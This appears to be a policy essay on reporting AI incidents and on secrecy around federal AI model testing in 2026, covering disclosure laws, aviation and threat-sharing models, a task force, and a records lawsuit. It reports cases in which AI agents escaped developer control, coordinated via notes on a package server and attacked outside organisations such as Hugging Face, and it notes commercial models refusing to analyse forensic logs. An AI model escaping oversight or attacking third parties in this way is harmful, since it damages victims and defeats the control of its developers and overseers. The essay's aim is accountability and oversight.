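A company may need time to confirm what happened and find the right office, but it can send a first notice before it finishes investigating. In that notice it can give the date, the system involved and the addresses the agents used, and say that it is still checking. The system's owner can then search its records before it routinely deletes them, and decide whether anyone needs a warning. The owner may also know things the developer can't, such as whether a page that looked harmless contained patients' details.

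The public doesn't need to know everything at that point. If the portal had an unrepaired weakness, announcing it immediately could help criminals. That is a reason to tell the government before the public, as in the disclosure of software flaws, but it doesn't justify delaying the report to the government.

### Laws that didn't apply

California already had a reporting law, SB 53, when the agents attacked Hugging Face. It gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. An official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. An AI system's escape from control generally meets the threshold only if it results in death or injury.

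New York and Illinois, like California, have passed laws on critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks it "far from clear" that the breach triggered any of the three laws. LawAI argues for mandatory reporting because companies know far more about the technology than governments do and may be reluctant to disclose serious failures. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

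A threshold based on injury also means the law provides little early warning. The most valuable report in this case would have been one made in May, when agents had reached the internet but hadn't yet done much harm. Lawmakers could require a short private report for an escape like that and a public one for an attack on an outside organisation.

### Confidential reports, as in aviation

American aviation has a system for reporting near misses. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no one had passed the warning on to other airlines.

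Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report such events to NASA, which can't punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for patterns, sends out warnings and publishes many of the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

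The public gets candid reports but loses the ability to hold a particular pilot or airline to account. Passengers can read about a near miss but can't find out whether it happened on their flight. NASA's warnings have led to changes in procedures and equipment, but it's hard to say how many crashes the system has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons too. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often something happens.

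Removing names would work less well for AI developers. There are so few that readers would recognize the company in a report that "an unnamed company's agents attacked a large model-hosting site." It would work better for individual employees. Someone who saw the message board in May, or disagreed with the decision on 27 June, could have reported it without asking a manager. This is close to the hotline that Wasil and colleagues proposed, but adds a body to receive reports that can't punish anyone.

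A separate federal agency also investigates aviation accidents publicly. When a plane crashes, the airline can't choose the investigators' questions or remove passages from their report. An AI incident-reporting system that copied only aviation's confidential reporting would give developers protection that airlines don't have.

### Centres for sharing threats

Banks, power companies and other industries share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, which the US government began to encourage in 1998. A bank that is attacked sends its centre the technical traces, such as the addresses the attacker used. The centre can remove the bank's name and alert the other members, who search their own systems for the same traces. Each warning has a colour code that shows how widely recipients may share it.

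Through such a centre, Hugging Face could have circulated the name of OpenAI's server. The centre could also have helped it analyse its attack logs. Hugging Face first gave the logs to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. A centre could verify investigators in advance and arrange access for them.

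The public gets little from these centres. Members learn how to block an attack, but not necessarily who made a mistake or whether that party had ignored earlier signs. Small organisations may not belong, and a centre run by AI developers might leave out the companies and agencies that the developers' agents attack.

Their members can warn one another within hours, faster than any published report, but they share only when they see a benefit. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the volume of threat data passing through the government's own automated sharing programme had fallen by more than 90 percent in two years. This was mainly because one large contributor had stopped sending data.

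A sharing centre and a confidential reporting system therefore serve different purposes, and neither replaces a public account. OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face breach from 20 July onward is a reasonable model for the order of disclosure. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next, and published a fuller report five weeks later. But OpenAI chose that order itself, and it was slower in the Medicare case.

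### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force on AI and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

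The White House gave few details, so most of what is known about the charter comes from press accounts. Hindustan Times reports that the group will examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. The group's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Its report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation.

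The charter also asks whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. "Attempts to bypass safeguards" needs a narrower definition, because the government would get far more reports than anyone could read if the term included every user who tries to talk a chatbot out of its rules. A
 definition limited to agents that get around a developer's controls would have covered the events of May.

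The group has 120 days to report, which gives it until 1 February 2027 if counted from 4 October. Its early results are modest. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said on 17 October that the government had told Anthropic to help organisations affected by its agents repair their systems. He was discussing a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said of companies whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," and used the case to explain why the group was considering mandatory reports.

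### An intelligence chief in charge

Clayton's office already coordinates agencies that guard their information from one another, and he can read both the NSA's classified test results and secret reports on foreign AI programmes. That would help in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where for several days nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents belonged to a criminal, a foreign state or an American company. He also used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so he has experience making companies disclose bad news.

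He has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. Their disclosure rules are nearly opposite. Under SEC rules, a listed company must publicly report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, though the attorney general can allow a delay for national security. The Federal Reserve keeps most of its bank examiners' findings confidential, partly because a worrying report could start a run on a bank. In its report, the force will have to choose between these approaches or say which incidents each should cover.

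The main argument against Clayton is that intelligence agencies classify by habit. Once his office had combined an incident report with secret intelligence, it might be unable to show the result to the victim. Victims such as Hugging Face, a rural hospital or an Australian health agency need the technical traces, but most of their staff don't have American clearances. His office also oversees agencies, including the NSA, that want the same models for their own work. A company may also hesitate to send a candid report to a group whose vice chair, the FTC chairman, can sue the company. Aviation reports go to NASA rather than the regulator for this reason.

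Two Democratic representatives criticised the task force. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or publicity. A reporting law would continue to bind companies under the next president, who could abolish a task force on the first day in office.

Sending the reports to a civilian office such as CAISI would remove much of the worry about Clayton. That office could warn those affected, publish regular summaries, and pass to Clayton's office only the cases that suggest a foreign attack. CAISI has also dealt with developers for years, though it would need more staff than its present budget allows.

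### Shared definitions and the channel with China

In October, the NSA, CISA and CAISI issued guidance that at least gives companies a common term. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents "take significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Its ten practices are meant to help organisations plan for, recognise, contain and report such incidents during tests. The NSA lists unsanctioned network activity, data theft and the takeover of other systems as examples.

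The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits this definition. The May message board is a harder case, because agents leaving notes for one another on a package server had no obvious effect on the outside world. An organisation that waited for "real-world impacts" might dismiss the same warning that OpenAI missed. The guidance is also voluntary, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

Incidents can cross borders, as the Medicare case did. In September the United States and China announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The channel could help in the first days after an attack, when a government finds an unknown AI agent in its power grid and has to decide whether another state sent it. A quick message that a company had lost control of a test could prevent retaliation.

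The announcement alone doesn't show that either government has used the channel, and each has reasons to distrust what it hears through it. A state could call a deliberate attack an accident, and admitting a real accident would reveal something about its most advanced models. The two governments could agree in advance to share a few easily checked facts, such as the addresses the agents used and when the developer shut them down.

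The US government also can't report an incident it hasn't been told about. From 13 to 20 July, even OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, an American official answering a call from Beijing that week could have sincerely but wrongly denied any American involvement.

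## Congress and the courts: access to the rules of secret testing

In August 2026 five senators and a nonprofit group separately asked the Trump administration for the rules it uses to review AI models before release. Both wanted the voluntary framework under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which governs how developers take part and who gets early access. Neither asked for the NSA's secret test questions. By early November the administration had not released any of the framework.

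### The senators' letter

Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to senior officials on 3 August, the day the White House said the framework was finished. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, they asked how officials would decide whether a model was a national-security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal the decision or fix the problem.

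CyberScoop reports that the senators thought the administration had been too passive when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and had overstepped when it cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. Their main argument was commercial. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they wrote that customers who fear a "black-box" process might suddenly cut off an American model may choose a Chinese one instead. The administration wants American AI to dominate, so it has reason to take this argument seriously, whatever it thinks about transparency.

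In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), the senators gave officials 30 days to send an unclassified response, "with a classified annex if necessary". Under this format, officials must decide which sentences need protection, so that one secret number doesn't keep a whole document secret. Senator Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Senator Warner's office, 2026), already hears classified information that most senators don't, but he can't repeat a classified answer to a hospital or a small developer that wants to know the rules.

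The 30 days ran out in early September. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still pressing for answers, so any private reply had evidently not satisfied them. Officials can ignore a letter from five members of the minority because it has no legal force.

*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also urged Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the benchmark might need to be secret, but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works" (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

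Forlini (2026) reported that several companies travelled to Washington on 4 August to review the current draft. Campus Technology, citing Politico, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had earlier sent the White House joint comments asking to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference during development, and that the White House agreed. The rule may be sensible, but three of the companies under review helped to write it, while their smaller competitors had no access to it.

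### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent freedom of information requests on 7 August to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that handles export controls. It asked for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms they had agreed to and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July.

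The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had few staff to search. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau missed the ten-day legal deadline for answering the request for faster handling, and the science office said the request had to be submitted another way. On 1 September the group sued all four in the federal court in Washington.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) claims that the agencies wrongly failed to speed up the request and to hand over the records. Its lawyers asked the judge to order a search by 15 September and, by the end of that month, the release of everything not exempt, with a list of anything withheld. They argue that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so an answer on the normal timetable would describe decisions nobody could still influence. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that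 applies while a case continues, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

The lawyers say they don't want classified information, including the benchmark and its threshold. They quote an unnamed White House official who told Axios in August, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". If the framework was unclassified, the government would need a reason other than classification to withhold it.

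### Thirty records, all withheld

On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The government answered on 30 October with a letter and an index of what it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It withheld all of it, 30 records with 60 pages in total, and said it could not separate out any part for release:

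| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | Classified; protected by another law; privileged |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged |
| 27 emails and a Commerce Department letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release | 46 | Classified; protected by another law; commercial |

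The government now claims that a document is exempt as classified, although an official had called it unclassified. Both statements could be true, because a senior official may classify a document after someone has requested it. The judge can ask who did so and when. In its letter, the government says release could cause "grave damage to national security", which falls between "serious" and "exceptionally grave" damage and isn't the test for any of the three classification levels. This may only be loose drafting, but officials should at least be able to say which level they chose.

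The other grounds vary in strength. The privilege for internal advice fits a draft order with notes from government lawyers, but it is a poor fit for the framework if the framework is final, because courts don't let agencies hide the rules they apply by calling them advice. Officials have defended the secrecy partly by saying that the framework is still evolving, although the White House had announced that it was finished. They have also cited a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information, which protects technical warnings that companies give the government. It's hard to see how that law would cover seven pages of rules the government wrote itself.

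The commercial claim is more persuasive. The government says it drew the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, and a developer could lose business if competitors saw its customers' names. That risk could justify removing names, but not withholding the number of partners or the reasons for choosing them.

The index lists messages about partners from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing organisations for early access five weeks before the date on the framework. The first message may concern Mythos 5, which Commerce partly released on 26 June, or GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited at about that time. Either way, the description suggests that officials were treating at least one model as covered. The index lists no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, and its only record on legal authority is the draft order.

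The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed for its 6 November article. The case could still end in full release, partial release or no release.

### Who can look inside

Judges and several other kinds of overseer can see classified material. They differ in whether they understand AI testing and what they can do about a mistake:

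| Overseer | Clearance | Technical skill | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Members have access by office; staff need clearances | A small staff, few of them AI specialists | Subpoenas, budgets and new laws |
| Inspectors general | Yes | Mostly auditors and investigators, who can hire specialists | Wide access to records, but they can only recommend changes |
| Federal judges | Access by office; clerks need clearances | None required | Can order the release of a record |
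| Employees who report a problem | Only if their work requires it | Often the best of anyone | Can only alert someone else |

The law requires the executive branch to keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. Officials might argue that scoring a commercial product doesn't count as an intelligence activity, but the committees also authorise the NSA's spending and can insist on being told. But officials usually choose the speakers and the slides at a classified briefing. Members can't ask an outside engineer about what they heard, and they may misremember it. When Warner and an unnamed official disagreed about the Mythos test, the public had no document to settle the matter. A written answer with an annex would have avoided this.

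The committees can also try to make classified information public. In 2018 the House committee voted to release a classified memo about FBI surveillance, and President Trump approved the release. The Senate can overrule a president's objection, but only if a majority votes to do so. Congress seems unlikely to go that far in a dispute over one model's score.

An inspector general works inside an agency and reports to both its head and Congress. An inspector general could read the logs of a classified test, interview the testers and check whether two companies with similar models were treated similarly. The defence secretary can block some of the Pentagon inspector general's inquiries on national-security grounds, but must explain this to Congress. Inspectors general are easier to remove than judges. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal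 judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate them.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office and requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Congress can still ask the office for an audit, because the office's authority doesn't come from the order. But intelligence agencies have often resisted the office's auditors, so giving them a specific legal right to see the benchmark would help.

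In 1973 the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act didn't let judges examine withheld records to check whether they were properly classified. Congress gave judges that power the following year, over President Gerald Ford's veto, and they can now read such records privately. The requester's lawyers usually can't attend the review, so nobody who has read the record argues for releasing it. But the framework is only seven pages long, so a judge could read it in a few minutes and ask officials to explain, line by line, what harm release would do given what the companies already know.

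Even if a judge found that officials had wrongly withheld the rules, the judge wouldn't decide whether the rules were good. Protect Democracy didn't sue the NSA or ask for the benchmark, so the court wouldn't examine the quality of the test even if the group won completely.

### Whistleblowers

The people running a test are the most likely to notice its faults. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee or contractor can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it until a public dispute forced its release. The present director also leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force,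 so he might have to forward a complaint about his own project.

Most employees of AI developers can't use this channel. California's SB 53 protects some staff at large developers who report a catastrophic danger. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting current and former AI workers who tell federal officials, Congress or people within their company about security failures, lawbreaking or serious dangers. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with members of both parties in May 2025. Workers whose employers retaliated could complain to the Labor Department and later sue.

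The bill seems not to have passed by mid-September 2026. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups still listed whistleblower protections among the measures that "deserve Congress's attention". They cited several whistleblowers' accounts as a reason to act, but did not include such protections in their minimum demands. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

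Security officials are reasonably concerned that an upset employee might give secrets to someone who can't protect them. A law can deal with this by naming cleared recipients, such as the intelligence committees' staff and the inspectors general. It would also need to set out how company staff can reach them, since an engineer who has never held a clearance is unlikely to know.

### Twenty-five years of weapons tests

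Congress has already tried to make secretive weapons testing public. In 1983 it created a Pentagon office to test weapons independently of the people buying them, and required it to report every year. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says that the law made clear those reports should be unclassified, and that a 2011 law requires unclassified reports of this kind to be posted online.

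On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, took 25 years of the unclassified reports off the public website. A reader now needs a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said it removed them because foreign adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

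This is the aggregation argument, and it has some merit. One report might mention that a ship's radar performs badly in heavy rain, a second that its backup takes ten minutes to start, and a third which ships have not received the upgrade. Each fact is fairly harmless alone, but an enemy could combine them to work out which ship to attack and when. An analyst could always have done this, but an AI model can read all 25 years of reports in an afternoon. American classification rules already cover such combinations.

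The argument is weaker for reports that have been online for years. A foreign intelligence service interested in American weapons has probably kept copies, so removing the reports mainly affects people who had no reason to save them. The Pentagon could also have used an AI model to find the dangerous combinations in the reports and removed only those. That wouldn't be perfect, because information that looks harmless today might become dangerous when combined with a fact published next year, but it would have left most of the reports public.

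The reports were useful because they exposed faults. Along with the Government Accountability Office's yearly assessment, they were the public's main source of information on large weapons programmes, including the $1.6 trillion F-35 fighter. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that hiding malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths. The office that produced the reports had meanwhile shrunk from 126 staff to 30 and lost oversight of 90 programmes. Outsiders therefore lost access to its findings when it was also less able to catch problems. Officials had also taken the reports offline for a while after the attacks of September 2001, but they still gave printed copies to news organisations.

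Scores from AI tests can be combined in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government names which models are covered and UK AISI publishes hacking scores for both covered and uncovered models. If the highest-scoring uncovered model gets 52 and the lowest-scoring covered one gets 58, anyone can guess that the NSA's threshold is roughly equivalent to a score between 52 and 58. Officials should consider this when deciding what to publish, though the guess does limited harm without the NSA's tasks.

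### Remedies and the security case against them

The senators wanted a "public, durable, and technically grounded" framework in law, and Congress could require it to include published criteria and error rates. Besides citing the risk to the threshold, officials could object that attackers would learn from a high miss rate that dangerous models get through. Error rates could also reveal individual results, because the NSA may review only a few models a year. If it reviewed four harmless models and reported that it had wrongly flagged 25 percent, everyone would know it had made one mistake, and the developers could probably work out which model was involved. To avoid this, the NSA could give the committees yearly figures and publish totals that cover several years. It could publish the criteria immediately, since they don't reveal individual results.

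An unclassified summary of each decision would take little work to write, but the public summary of prewar intelligence on Iraq left out doubts and dissents that were in the classified version. Someone who has read both versions, such as a committee staffer or an inspector general, should therefore have to confirm publicly that the summary omits no important doubt or dissent. The security objection is that a series of summaries could reveal what the NSA can detect. A standard form with a few fixed headings would reveal less than free text, but the public would also learn less.

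Cleared outside reviewers, such as the federally funded centres that Liu proposed, could check the test itself. Each additional reviewer might leak or be recruited by a spy, so two or three are better than twenty. The larger risk may be to their independence, because the government can withdraw a clearance, and a specialist who depends on it for other work may hesitate to criticise. Reviewers should have fixed terms and the right to publish one sentence saying that they disagree with a decision, without giving the reasons, so that Congress would at least know when to ask for those reasons.

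Fixed dates for declassification need no new law. Officials can already tie the end of secrecy to an event instead of the usual ten years, and a model's general release would be an obvious event to choose for declassifying the decision and its timing. The reasons for the decision might have to stay secret until the NSA has replaced the tasks they describe. A working attack on software that hospitals still use should stay secret for longer, and a nuclear answer key perhaps indefinitely. An automatic date would also release some secrets that turn out to matter more than expected, so officials would want the power to extend it. They should have to give written reasons each time so that extensions don't become routine.

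Developers could also get a right of appeal. Officials might object that they can't explain a decision without revealing the test, and that a court case would outlast the 30-day window. In a similar case, President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon in 2012. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have been shown the unclassified evidence and allowed to answer it, but had no right to see the classified evidence. An AI developer may have a weaker claim than Ralls, because the framework is voluntary and Trump's order says that it creates no rights. Congress could give developers the same protection and have a panel with security clearances decide appeals within a week.

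An appeal wouldn't catch a dangerous model that the NSA had wrongly cleared, so that mistake needs the outside reviewers.

### From January 2027

Democrats will control Congress from January. Their requests so far are the best guide to what they will examine, though these requests are not a published agenda. The senators want to know who decides that a model is dangerous. Khanna has asked why CAISI's assessments stopped, and Liccardo and three colleagues have asked for the technical evidence behind the order against Anthropic. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, asked for a private briefing by 11 November on the president's use of chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Their request covered records, contracts and security in the White House, not the testing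 of models.

When a party wins control of a chamber, its senior member on a committee usually becomes chair, and a chair can generally get a subpoena. But the White House can fight a subpoena in court. The House judiciary committee subpoenaed Trump's former lawyer Don McGahn in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. If a dispute over the AI framework took that long, developers would release several generations of models before it ended.

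Congress may have more success using the 2015 law that shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. A senior official said in July that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. The law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then extended it twice for short periods. Lawmakers could offer a long extension on the condition that the White House publish GOLD EAGLE's terms and the legal basis for the review framework. They would have to be willing to let the protection lapse if the White House refused. A lapse would slow the sharing of warnings among the companies and agencies that repair software flaws.
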